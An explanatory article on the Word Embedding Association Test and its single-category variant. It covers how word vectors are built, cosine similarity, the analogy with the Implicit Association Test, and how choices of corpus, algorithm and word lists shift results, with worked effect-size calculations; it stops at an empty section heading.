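# The Word Embedding Association Test and its single-category form: measuring which of two poles a word leans towards

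## What the tests measure and the ideas behind them

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for associations between words. It uses vectors, which are lists of numbers that a computer has learned for each word from a large body of text. The test checks whether two groups of words differ in how close their vectors are to those of two opposed sets of words. For instance, the names of flowers may be closer to *love* and *peace* than the names of insects are. A single-category form of the test (SC-WEAT) scores one word at a time.

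*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, introduced the WEAT as a counterpart to a psychological test that times people's responses. The draft dates from August 2016, and *Science* published the paper in April 2017. Narayanan announced the draft in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post that uses "bias" in a morally neutral sense. In this work, the word covers prejudices, facts about the world such as the share of women in an occupation, and harmless preferences such as the one for flowers over insects.

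### How a word gets its vector

A word embedding is a vector that represents a word. An algorithm learns it from the contexts in which the word occurs. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, which is known as the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with *ongchoi*, a word for water spinach that few English speakers know. Someone who reads of ongchoi sautéed with garlic, ongchoi over rice and ongchoi leaves in salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because words like *spinach* and *chard* appear in similar contexts.

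A computer can make the same inference by counting. For each occurrence of a word in a corpus (a collection of texts), it counts the words within, say, four places on either side. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin give, *pie* occurs near *cherry* 442 times and near *digital* 5 times, while *computer* occurs near *cherry* twice and near *digital* 1,670 times. A word's row of counts is already a vector. Words that people use in similar ways get similar rows even if they never appear next to each other, as may be true of *car* and *automobile*.

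Vectors of raw counts have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. Newer methods learn short vectors, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers. One of them, word2vec, starts with random vectors and adjusts them as it passes through the text. Where *jam* occurs near *apricot*, the algorithm moves the vectors of the two words closer together. It also draws words at random, such as *Tolstoy* or *matrix*, and moves the vector for *apricot* away from theirs.

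Caliskan and colleagues took most of their results from another method, GloVe, which works from the whole table of counts at once. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words *ice* and *steam*. They computed, from six billion words of text, the probability that each of four other words appears in the context of *ice* and in the context of *steam*:

| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
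|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability near *ice* | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| Probability near *steam* | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
| Ratio, *ice* to *steam* | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

The ratio picks out what separates ice from steam. It is high for *solid*, low for *gas*, and near 1 for *water*, which goes with both, and for *fashion*, which goes with neither. GloVe builds such ratios into the vectors by looking for numbers that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

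w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j = log X_ij

Here X_ij is the number of times word j occurs near word i, w_i is the vector of word i, and c_j is a second vector that represents word j as a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The terms b_i and b_j are single numbers that account for how common each word is. Pairs that never occur together have no weight in the fit, and a cap on the weights keeps very frequent pairs from dominating it. If two words have similar neighbours in similar proportions, their equations are nearly identical, so nearly the same vector solves both.

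This procedure doesn't refer to meaning or to the pleasantness of flowers. The algorithm places words only by the contexts they share, and Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors released by GloVe's developers, so the associations in the vectors come from the text. These facts address an objection from a reader of the Princeton CITP post, that any prejudice in the vector space might be the researchers' own if they had built it themselves. The researchers' judgment does affect which words are compared.

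Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word, so *mouse* has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer accessory. Language models also compute contextual embeddings, which change with the sentence around the word. *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda, 2026) describes a further limit that critics of the approach have long stressed. A model that learns from text alone has no contact with the things the words refer to, so the position of *wasp* reflects how people write about wasps.

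### Cosine similarity

To compare two vectors, one usually takes the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors v and w the formula is

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Take the counts above and draw each word as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with its *pie* count running across and its *computer* count running up. *Cherry*, at (442, 2), lies almost flat. *Digital*, at (5, 1670), and *information*, at (5, 3325), both stand almost upright. For *cherry* and *information* the cosine is

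(442 × 5 + 2 × 3325) / (442 × 3325) ≈ 0.006

with the lengths in the denominator rounded to whole numbers. The two arrows are nearly at right angles. For *digital* and *information* the cosine is 1.000 to three decimal places. When Jurafsky and Martin include a third count, for the word *data*, the figures become 0.018 and 0.996.

The *information* arrow is about twice as long as the *digital* one, but this doesn't affect the cosine, which divides by the arrows' lengths. Without that division, common words would score high with almost every word because their counts are larger.

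A single cosine is still a crude measure. Stanford NLP's page on GloVe points out that *man* and *woman* are similar, because both describe human beings, but also opposites, and one number cannot express both relations. Caliskan and colleagues add that many words have several meanings, which makes any one pair of words noisy, and that distances between embeddings have no intuitive interpretation. A cosine of 0.3, for example, is neither high nor low in itself. They therefore average over small sets of words and compare cosines with each other, a design they took from psychology.

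### The Implicit Association Test

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with a thought experiment. First, you say "hello" to every male face or male name and "goodbye" to every female one, which is easy. Then you keep the rule for faces but reverse it for names, so that a male face and a female name both call for "hello". Most people will slow down or make mistakes, because they already associate the faces with the names. The size of the slowdown measures the strength of that association.

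The test itself replaces the greetings with two keys on a keyboard and has five steps. With flowers and insects it might run as follows:

1. Sort names of flowers (left key) from names of insects (right key).
2. Sort pleasant words (left) from unpleasant words (right).
3. Do both tasks in alternation, so that flowers share a key with pleasant words.
4. Learn the flower and insect task again with the keys swapped.
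5. Do both tasks in alternation again, so that insects now share a key with pleasant words.

Thirty-two psychology students at the University of Washington took this test. On average, they responded about 167 milliseconds faster when flowers and pleasant words shared a key. Greenwald and colleagues calculated an effect size of 1.35 from the logarithms of the response times; by convention, 0.8 is large. Across this test and a parallel one with musical instruments and weapons, the gap averaged 223 milliseconds for students who did the easy pairing first and 129 for those who did it second.

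The students also rated the same categories on paper, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the response-time scores, at 0.19 on average. Greenwald and colleagues had expected the two to diverge, since they designed the IAT to detect automatic associations that people may not report. They also acknowledged that the correlation might be weak because nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects, which leaves little variation between people. Psychologists still dispute how valid and reliable the IAT is as a measure of individuals' attitudes.

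### Cosine in the place of reaction time

Caliskan and colleagues kept the IAT's comparison and, in most cases, its word lists, but replaced response time with cosine similarity. A high cosine in the WEAT is evidence that two words are associated in a body of text, just as a fast response in the IAT is evidence that a person associates two categories.

The vocabulary carried over as well. Target words are the words whose leaning the researcher wants to measure, such as the flowers *aster*, *clover* and *tulip* and the insects *ant*, *flea* and *wasp*. Attribute words are the two opposed sets that define the poles, such as *caress*, *freedom* and *health* against *abuse*, *crash* and *filth*. The flower and insect test has 25 words in each of the four sets. Caliskan and colleagues ran ten comparisons using GloVe vectors from a web crawl of 840 billion words, and all ten results went in the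 direction they expected from research on people.

Some independent evidence supports substituting distance between word vectors for reaction time. Boleda reports that these distances reproduce a range of human behaviour, including priming, in which people respond faster to *doctor* if they have just read or heard *hospital*. However, priming is a different task from sorting words under a shared key, and the analogy needs care at several points.

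Caliskan and colleagues warn that the "subjects" in their experiments are words, not people. In the flower and insect IAT, the sample is 32 students, and a large effect size means that the gap in response time is large compared with its variation from student to student. In the WEAT, the sample is 50 nouns, and a large effect size means that the flower names separate cleanly from the insect names. Because the two effect sizes measure different things, comparing them cannot show whether a corpus is "more biased" than a group of students.

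Caliskan and colleagues compare the result to an average over everyone who contributed to the corpus, which cannot be used to recover individual writers or show how they differ. A mild dislike of wasps among all the writers could produce much the same result as a strong dislike among a few. The writers are also not a representative sample of any population, since nobody controls who writes web text.

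Another objection is to the word "implicit". *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the WEAT measures the combined effect of explicit and implicit bias and cannot separate the two. This seems right. The IAT puts people under time pressure so that they have little chance to manage their answers, but writers can take their time choosing words, and a corpus contains openly stated opinions as well as unconscious habits of phrasing. A WEAT result is good evidence of an association in the text, but much weaker evidence of attitudes the writers would have preferred to keep to themselves.

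### Valence and the two questions

The poles in the flower and insect test are the two ends of valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a word's meaning is. The psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues found in 1957 that valence is one of three main dimensions of words' emotional meaning; the others are arousal (how intense the emotion is) and dominance (how much control the word suggests). People can rate words for valence directly. In Jurafsky and Martin's sample ratings, *courageous* scores 8.0, *music* 7.7, *cub* 6.7 and *heartbreak* 2.5. Caliskan notes in the 2023 overview *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* that valence is closely linked to attitudes, which helps explain why researchers measure it more often than any other polarity. The method works with other poles too, and the 2017 tests set career against family, male terms against female terms, and temporary against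 permanent.

The WEAT measures whether two groups of target words lean differently between the poles, such as whether flower names as a group lean more towards pleasant words than insect names do. The SC-WEAT measures which way one word leans, with no second group for comparison. Caliskan's example is *scientist*, which leans towards male rather than female words in GloVe vectors.

Both scores are relative. Suppose that *gearbox* had an average cosine of 0.08 with the pleasant words and 0.03 with the unpleasant ones. It would lean towards "pleasant" by 0.05, despite being close to neither pole. If *childhood* had averages of 0.45 and 0.40, it would lean the same way by the same amount, although it would be much closer to both poles. The table for *ice* and *steam* shows the same effect in real counts. *Water* is more than a hundred times as likely as *fashion* to appear near either word,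 yet *water* and *fashion* both have ratios close to 1. Comparing two poles cancels whatever a word shares with both, which is useful when the poles have much in common, as opposites often do. It also discards information about how close the word is to either pole.

The two-group test also compares the groups with each other. If flowers and insects both leaned towards the pleasant words, but flowers leaned further, the WEAT would give a result in favour of flowers, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the text treats insects as unpleasant. The IAT has the same property. Greenwald and colleagues describe their score as a measure of relative attitudes, and a student who likes insects but likes flowers more could produce the usual gap.

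## Choosing the word vectors and the word lists

Before calculating a score, a researcher has to choose a set of word vectors and the words to look up in it. Both choices affect the size of the result, and either can reverse its direction.

### Corpus, period, language and algorithm

Many researchers download ready-made vectors, such as the GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues used, which were trained on a web crawl. These suit questions about general usage, or about software that contains the same vectors. To study one newspaper or one genre of book review, researchers train vectors on that text alone. Either way, the result describes how the writers of the corpus used words. Showing that the public shares the association requires other evidence.

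The same word lists can give very different results on different texts. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained GloVe vectors on Simple English Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, then used each set to compare musical instruments with weapons for pleasantness. The effect size (the gap between the two groups in units of the scores' standard deviation) was 0.11 for Wikipedia and 1.32 for the newspaper. The newspaper vectors were also longer (200 numbers instead of 75), so the text may not account for the whole difference.

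The word lists have to suit the period of the corpus. *Awful*, which is in a standard list of unpleasant words, once meant "awe-inspiring", and *NASA*, which is in a standard list of science words, didn't exist before 1958. Old texts also contain unusual spellings and scanning errors, so the same word can appear in several forms. For this reason, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) compares embeddings of historical text partly by how well they recognise misspelt words.

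The algorithm that produces the vectors also matters. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) ran the 2017 tests on vectors that three algorithms produced from English Wikipedia. These included CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the sequences of letters in it.

| Effect size, English Wikipedia | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
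|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Male and female names, career or family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | −0.28 | 1.16 | −0.09 |

The first three results hold for every algorithm. The association between European American names and pleasant words appears only with GloVe, and the two negative values are not statistically significant. Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText may be less sensitive to such associations because it uses letter sequences. That can't be the whole explanation, since CBOW doesn't use letter sequences and gave a similar result. An association should therefore appear with at least two algorithms before anyone attributes it to the corpus. The similarity measure mattered much less. Replacing the cosine with straight-line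 distance left the effect sizes nearly the same.

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce slightly different vectors. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 models with each of two algorithms on each of three corpora, changing only the random starting point. Most words' gender scores were reasonably consistent from run to run. Downloaded vectors also contain this random error because they come from a single run, and everyone who uses them gets the same error.

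### Where the standard lists come from

Most WEAT studies take their lists from the 2017 paper, which took them from psychology. *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality* (España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño, 2022) traces the longest ones further back. In a 1986 study, college students in Ohio rated words for pleasantness, and the developers of the IAT picked 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the results. The flowers, insects, instruments and weapons come from a 1969 study in which students in Maryland and Illinois wrote down as many examples of each category as they could in 30 seconds. The IAT's developers chose items from these that they considered unambiguous and familiar to their own students.

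A shorter pair of valence lists and the usual gender lists come from IATs that psychologists published in 2002:

| Pole | Words |
|---|---|
| Pleasant | friend, joy, laughter, love, peace, pleasure, happy, wonderful |
| Unpleasant | agony, failure, war, evil, awful, horrible, nasty, terrible |
| Male | man, boy, son, brother, male, he, him, his |
| Female | woman, girl, daughter, sister, female, she, her, hers |

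None of these poles has a single official word list. For the test of science against arts, Caliskan and colleagues used gender lists that contain *uncle*, *aunt* and grandparents but not *man* or *woman*. Their long unpleasant list contains *bomb* and *evil* when the targets are people's names, but *agony* and *prison* instead when the targets are flowers or weapons. The difference matters for weapons because *bomb* is one of the targets, and a word that is both a target and an attribute has a cosine of 1 with itself, which would inflate its score. A study should therefore print its lists in full rather than just refer to "the standard pleasant words".

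### Set sizes and missing words

The two target groups must be the same size, because the WEAT's significance test repeatedly splits all the target words into two equal groups. The attribute sets can differ in size, because the formula uses the average for each set. All ten of the 2017 tests still use attribute sets of equal size, which makes the two averages about equally precise.

A common working rule is to use at least eight words in each attribute set. Eight is the length of the shorter lists in the 2017 paper, but the exact cutoff is arbitrary, and the paper's test of mental and physical illness has seven words per pole. A minimum is useful because each of n words contributes 1/n of the average. Suppose a target word has a cosine of 0.52 with one stray word in a pole and 0.20 with every other word. The stray word raises the average by 0.013 in a list of 25, by 0.04 in a list of eight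 and by 0.16 in a list of two. Very short lists can also produce extreme effect sizes. Eight good words are still better than 25 doubtful ones, because adding words helps only if they belong to the pole.

Some words on a list may be rare in the corpus or missing from it. The longest list of names in the 2017 paper began with 50 African American and 50 European American names. Eighteen of the African American names were too rare in the web crawl, so Caliskan and colleagues dropped them, then removed 18 European American names at random to keep the groups the same size. This did not match the groups on frequency, because one lost its rarest names and the other lost a random selection. A researcher with the same problem could repeat the random removal many times and report the range of results, or remove names of similar frequency from both groups.

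Missing words also complicate comparisons between corpora. When Caliskan and colleagues repeated a test of names on word2vec vectors from Google News, they had 18 names per group, compared with 16 in the web crawl. The extra names could account for part of any difference between the two results. Restricting both tests to the words that both vocabularies contain is safer. FastText can build a vector for a word that never appeared in the corpus, so the researcher should count occurrences in the corpus itself.

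Rare words are a problem even when the vectors include them. Brunet and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much each newspaper article contributes to a WEAT result. When they removed the most influential 0.07% of articles and retrained the vectors, the association of science with men and arts with women reversed. Many of the most influential articles contained *hers* or dealt with astronomy, and *hers* and *astronomy* were the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can greatly change a rare word's vector, and that word has the same weight in the average as a common one.

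### What a good pole needs

Each word in a pole should have one main meaning in the corpus and should resemble the words in the opposite pole in frequency and part of speech. The two poles should differ in only one respect.

Even the standard lists don't fully meet the first requirement. *Fly* is also a verb, *cricket* is also a sport, and *rose* is also the past tense of *rise*. These other meanings hardly matter in an IAT, where people know they are sorting flowers from insects, but a static embedding combines all of a word's uses in one vector. Caliskan and colleagues had this problem with first names such as *Will*, so they averaged all the name vectors and discarded the 20% of names furthest from the average. The same check works for a pole, where a word far from the rest of its list is worth reconsidering. Case-sensitive vectors, such as the web-crawl vectors, also help because they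 have separate entries for *Rose* and *rose*.

A topical word can do more damage than an ambiguous one. *Cancer* is in the long unpleasant list, and few people would dispute that it is unpleasant. But suppose that a researcher scores *oncologist* with eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, one of which is *cancer*. Let *oncologist* have an average cosine of 0.10 with the pleasant words, an average of 0.06 with seven of the unpleasant words, and a cosine of 0.62 with *cancer*. The average for the unpleasant pole is then

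(7 × 0.06 + 0.62) / 8 = 0.13

and the association score is 0.10 − 0.13 = −0.03, which leans towards unpleasant. Without *cancer*, the score is 0.10 − 0.06 = +0.04. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is real. *Oncologist* and *cancer* appear in the same texts because they share a topic, whatever the writers think of oncologists.

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, give more examples of this kind from published lists. They note that *cancer* may be more common in text about some demographic groups than others, which would make those groups look less pleasant. One list for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, so using it to test whether women are associated with domestic work is partly circular. A list for ugliness includes *fat* and *wrinkled*, which builds a stigma about weight and age into the test. A researcher may have good reason to include such words, but should do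 so deliberately.

The gender lists come close to the ideal because most of their words form pairs. *Brother* and *sister* are both common nouns for a sibling, so they differ in little besides gender. The worst pair is *his* and *hers*, because *his* corresponds to both *her* and *hers* and is far more frequent than *hers*. The short valence lists are less well matched. Six of the eight pleasant words are usually nouns, while at least four of the unpleasant words are adjectives (*terrible*, *horrible*, *nasty* and *awful*). If adjectives tend to lie closer to other adjectives, a target adjective will lean slightly towards "unpleasant" because of its part of speech. The career and family poles differ in even more ways, and words such as *salary* and *cousins* are not opposites. A result with those lists shows an association with one topic rather than another, not a position on a scale.

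### How far results move when the lists change

In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues tested one set of names with the long valence lists and again with the short ones. The effect size fell from 1.50 to 1.28 with GloVe vectors and from 1.24 to 0.72 with word2vec vectors. All four effects are in the same direction, but by the usual conventions the word2vec effect dropped from large to medium.

Antoniak and Mimno studied the problem more widely. They collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers and found that seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work on bias. They then trained word2vec models on newspaper articles, Wikipedia articles and book reviews, with 20 resampled versions of each corpus. In one experiment they took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to the unpleasant words in reviews of romance novels and in reviews of history and biography.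 Some lists showed almost no difference between the genres, and others showed a large one. A scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could have reached different conclusions depending on which list they used. The results vary partly because the lists don't all define the same thing. For example, one begins with *woman*, *women* and *she*, and another with *baker*, *counselor* and *nanny*.

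They also measured how well pairs of lists separate. For each pair, they drew a line through the vector space from one list's average to the other's, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and compared the two lists' mean ranks. On a scale from 0 to 1, career and family scored 0.93. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored 0.05, as expected for lists that both include *Harris* and *Robinson*. A low score is a good reason to reject a pair of lists, but a high score is not enough to accept one, because two lists can separate perfectly just by being unrelated. Among randomly generated lists, one of the best-separated pairs had *mile*, *yards* and *feet* in one list and *example*, *instance* and *purposes* in the other.

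van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt these experiments from the published description because the original code was not public. They confirmed most of the findings, including the wide variation between lists of female words. Antoniak and Mimno had found that the more similar two lists are, the less of the variation between their paired words lies along a single direction. In the reproduction, this trend appeared in the encyclopedia and newspaper text but was almost absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews.

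The study by Du and colleagues is more reassuring at first sight. They scored words for gender with 23 pairs such as *father* and *mother*, and asked whether the pairs agreed. Their measure was Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. For k pairs it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσ_i² / σ_T²)

where σ_i² is the variance of the scores from pair i across the target words, and σ_T² is the variance of the pairs' summed scores. If the pairs are unrelated, the two variances are equal and alpha is 0. If the pairs rise and fall together from word to word, the sum varies much more than its parts, and alpha approaches 1. Alpha was generally above 0.7, the usual threshold for acceptable consistency.

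This is consistent with the results of *Bad Seeds*. Alpha depends only on how scores vary from word to word, so it stays the same if one pair gives every word a score 0.1 higher than another pair does. A high alpha therefore supports conclusions about which of two words leans further towards "female". It gives much less support to a claim that a particular word leans towards "female" at all, since a shift of 0.1 could change the answer. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) finds that scores from individual pairs depend heavily on which pair one picks and on whether the target word is singular or plural.

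Du and colleagues also found that a list's consistency depends on the corpus. The eight mathematics words from the 2017 paper, which include *algebra*, *calculus*, *numbers* and *addition*, were consistent in posts from a science forum. In posts from a history forum, their consistency was low and varied with the algorithm and scoring formula. A plausible reason is that historians mostly use *numbers* and *addition* in their everyday senses. A list that worked in one study may need checking again on a new corpus.

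### Lists in other languages

Lauscher and Glavaš created XWEAT by machine-translating the 2017 lists into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish and having native speakers correct the results. Where a translation had a masculine and a feminine form, such as German *Freund* and *Freundin* for *friend*, they included both so that grammatical gender would not bias the pole. They left out the tests that rely on American names, because most of those names were missing from the other languages' vocabularies, but kept one that uses very common names such as *Paul* and *Lisa*.

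With fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia, flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were in every language, with effect sizes from 1.21 in Turkish to 1.67 in English. Results on the gender tests varied far more. The effect size for associating mathematics with men and arts with women was 1.30 in English, 0.46 and not significant in German, and −0.88 in Turkish. Yet Turkish had the highest effect size of the seven languages for science and arts, +1.72, although the two tests share most of their arts words and gender words. The word lists are a more plausible explanation for this pattern than culture, because Turkish uses the same pronoun for *he* and *she*, so three of the eight words in each gender list lose their gender in translation.

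España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found similar problems in the lists that should translate best. In Spanish, *blade* becomes *hoja*, which also means a sheet of paper, and *fiddle* and *violin* both become *violín*. The researchers therefore asked volunteers to write new lists of 25 flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things that were common in their own culture. The volunteers produced 82 usable sets of lists in nine languages, including 24 each in Italian and German and five in English.

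The results varied widely between people who spoke the same language. With vectors from about 1.8 billion words of English web text, three of the five English speakers' lists gave an effect for flowers and insects that was statistically compatible with zero. The words in those lists were as reasonable as the standard ones, so careful selection may explain part of the standard lists' strong results. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño conclude that a single list cannot represent a language. In their data, averaging over several people's lists also brought the languages' results closer together.

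### SD-WEAT

Another response to the problem is to let chance choose the lists. Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, propose a variant called SD-WEAT, which works as follows:

1. Put both attribute sets into one pool, for example all the male and female words.
2. Draw four words at random and divide them into two sets of two.
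3. Calculate the WEAT effect size with these sets as the poles.
4. Repeat this 100 times and take the standard deviation of the 100 effect sizes.

One draw might compare *male* and *female* with *woman* and *boy*, so gender largely cancels out. Another might compare two male words with two female ones. Swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the effect size, so the average over many draws is close to zero. Gray and colleagues therefore use the spread. The larger the spread, the more the gap between the target groups depends on which attribute words are drawn.

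Across the ten tests of 2017, SD-WEAT scores correlated with ordinary effect sizes at 0.79. Two of the tests use the same names with different valence lists. Their ordinary effect sizes were 1.50 and 1.28, and their SD-WEAT scores were 0.96 and 0.98. Sets of three or five words produced much the same pattern as sets of two. Gray and colleagues also trained nine models with each of four methods on samples of Wikipedia, and SD-WEAT scores varied less from model to model than WEAT scores did.

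SD-WEAT gains this stability by giving up the direction of the result. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so the score is the same whether flowers or insects are the more pleasant group. The method also still depends on the original choice of words, because its pool consists of the standard lists. Gray and colleagues' control raises a further doubt. They ran the procedure with random words from the GloVe vocabulary to see how much spread to expect by chance. For the two tests of gender with mathematics, science and arts, the spread with gender words was not significantly larger than with random words, although the ordinary WEAT found both associations significant. SD-WEAT may be useful where attribute words don't fall into two groups, as with several age bands. For two clear poles, it is better to keep the poles intact and vary the words within them.

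### A procedure for checking sensitivity

The simplest way to vary a pole is to leave out one word at a time, which needs no new vectors and very little computation. If a pole has n words, m is the target word's average cosine with them, and c is its cosine with the omitted word, the new average is

m + (m − c) / (n − 1)

For *oncologist* and *cancer*, this gives 0.13 + (0.13 − 0.62)/7 = 0.06, as before. A full check might run like this:

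1. Fix the lists before looking at any results. Record where each word came from, how often it occurs in the corpus, and which words were missing.
2. Calculate the result with the full lists.
3. Leave out each attribute word in turn and recalculate. Two lists of eight require 16 recalculations. In a two-group test, do the same with the target words, removing one from each group at a time to keep the groups equal.
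4. Note the lowest and highest results and any change of sign. Look up the words responsible, and read some of the sentences in which they occur. Remove a word only if it has the wrong meaning or topic, never because the result looks better without it, and report the result both ways.
5. Leave out related words together. If a list contains *cancer*, *sickness* and *death*, removing just one may change little because the other two still pull in the same direction.
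6. Resample the lists. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño drew 5,000 new versions of each list at random, allowing words to repeat. For the standard English flower and insect test on their web-text vectors, the effect size was 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.6.
7. Replace each pole with an independent list for the same concept, such as the short valence lists in place of the long ones. Resampling can't reveal a fault that runs through a whole list, but a second list may.
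8. Repeat the main result with vectors from another training run and, if possible, another algorithm.

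## Computing the two-group test

The WEAT uses two groups of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the flower and insect test, X contains the flowers, Y the insects, A the pleasant words and B the unpleasant ones. The calculation gives each target word a score, combines the scores into a difference between the groups, and divides that difference by the spread of the scores.

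### The association score

The association score of a word w is its mean cosine with the words in A minus its mean cosine with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b)

Suppose *tulip* has cosines of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22 with three pleasant words, and 0.18, 0.16 and 0.14 with three unpleasant words. The means are 0.26 and 0.16, so its association score is 0.10.

Averaging hides which attribute words are responsible, and subtracting cancels whatever the word shares with both poles.

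Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for a Python toolkit, puts the score in geometric terms. First, rescale every vector to length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors is simply their dot product. Then average the vectors in each pole and subtract the average for B from the average for A. The result is a vector d that points from the unpleasant pole to the pleasant one, and the association score is

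s(w, A, B) = w · d = |d| cos(w, d)

A typical embedding has 300 dimensions, but the score depends on only one direction, that of d. If the pleasant and unpleasant words have similar average vectors, d is short and every target word gets a small score. A score of 0.10 may therefore be large for one pair of poles and ordinary for another.

### The test statistic

The test statistic adds up the association scores in each group and subtracts one total from the other:

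s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ_{x∈X} s(x, A, B) − Σ_{y∈Y} s(y, A, B)

Here is an invented example with four flowers and four insects:

| Flower | Association score | Insect | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tulip | 0.10 | bee | 0.05 |
| daisy | 0.08 | moth | 0.00 |
| lily | 0.06 | flea | −0.02 |
| clover | 0.04 | wasp | −0.03 |
| **Sum** | **0.28** | | **0.00** |
| **Mean** | **0.07** | | **0.00** |

The statistic is 0.28 − 0.00 = 0.28, and the difference between the means is 0.07. The groups overlap, since *bee* scores higher than *clover*, but neither number shows this.

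The statistic is a sum, so it grows with the length of the lists. With 25 words in each group and the same means, it would be 25 × 0.07 = 1.75, so it is unsuitable for comparing tests of different sizes. It is mainly used in the permutation test, which regroups the same words many times and so keeps their number fixed.

The difference between the means equals the dot product of d with a second direction, which runs from the average insect vector to the average flower vector. The order of a dot product doesn't matter, so treating the pleasant and unpleasant words as targets and the flowers and insects as poles would also give 0.07. Researchers can therefore put a category such as gender on either side of the test without changing this difference. The effect size usually does change, because its standard deviation is calculated from the target words only.

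### The effect size

The WEAT effect size is the difference between the two groups' means, divided by the standard deviation of the association scores of all the target words:

effect size = [mean_{x∈X} s(x, A, B) − mean_{y∈Y} s(y, A, B)] / std_{w∈X∪Y} s(w, A, B)

The symbol X∪Y means both target groups together. In the example, the calculation is as follows:

1. The mean of all eight scores is 0.28 / 8 = 0.035.
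2. The differences from this mean are 0.065, 0.045, 0.025 and 0.005 for the flowers, and 0.015, −0.035, −0.055 and −0.065 for the insects.
3. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0156. Dividing by 8 gives 0.00195, and the square root is 0.0442.
4. The effect size is 0.07 / 0.0442 = 1.59, using the unrounded standard deviation.

Some researchers, including Brunet and colleagues, divide by N − 1 instead of N in the third step, where N is the number of target words. This gives the sample standard deviation, which would be 0.0472 here, with an effect size of 1.48. The formula in the 2017 paper doesn't specify which version to use. The choice matters less with longer lists, changing the result by about 6% for eight target words but only 1% for 50.

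Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If every score in the example were half as large, the statistic would fall to 0.14 and the difference between the means to 0.035, but the effect size would still be 1.59. The length of d cancels for the same reason. Effect sizes can therefore be compared between vector spaces with generally high cosines and spaces with generally low ones. But an effect size of 1.59 could come from a difference between the means of 0.07 or 0.007, so a study should report that difference as well. The effect size also cannot exceed 2, and large values should be read with that limit in mind.

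*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that the literature uses the effect size more than the test statistic or the p-value. However, WEFE, a Python library for measuring bias in embeddings, puts the test statistic in its main result field unless the user requests the effect size. In one example from its documentation, the test statistic is 0.463 and the effect size is 0.451, so a user could easily mistake one for the other.

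### What the sign means

A positive effect size means that X leans further towards A than Y does. Swapping the flowers with the insects, or the pleasant words with the unpleasant ones, changes 1.59 to −1.59, and doing both restores the original sign. A large negative value therefore indicates as strong an association as a large positive one. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) explains that a negative value means the association runs opposite to the one the researcher expected when ordering the lists.

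The sign doesn't show whether either group's mean is above or below zero. In the example, the insects' mean is exactly zero, so as a group they lean neither way, and the whole effect comes from the flowers. Adding 0.05 to all eight scores would make both groups lean towards "pleasant" and leave the effect size at 1.59.

Published explanations sometimes overlook this. GESIS Methods Hub's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)*, a tutorial for social scientists, compares mathematics words with arts words on male and female poles and gets a positive effect size. It concludes that the mathematics words are closer to the male terms and the arts words are closer to the female terms. The result shows only that the mathematics words lean further towards "male" than the arts words do. The mean for each group would show which pole that group leans towards.

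### The ten tests of 2017

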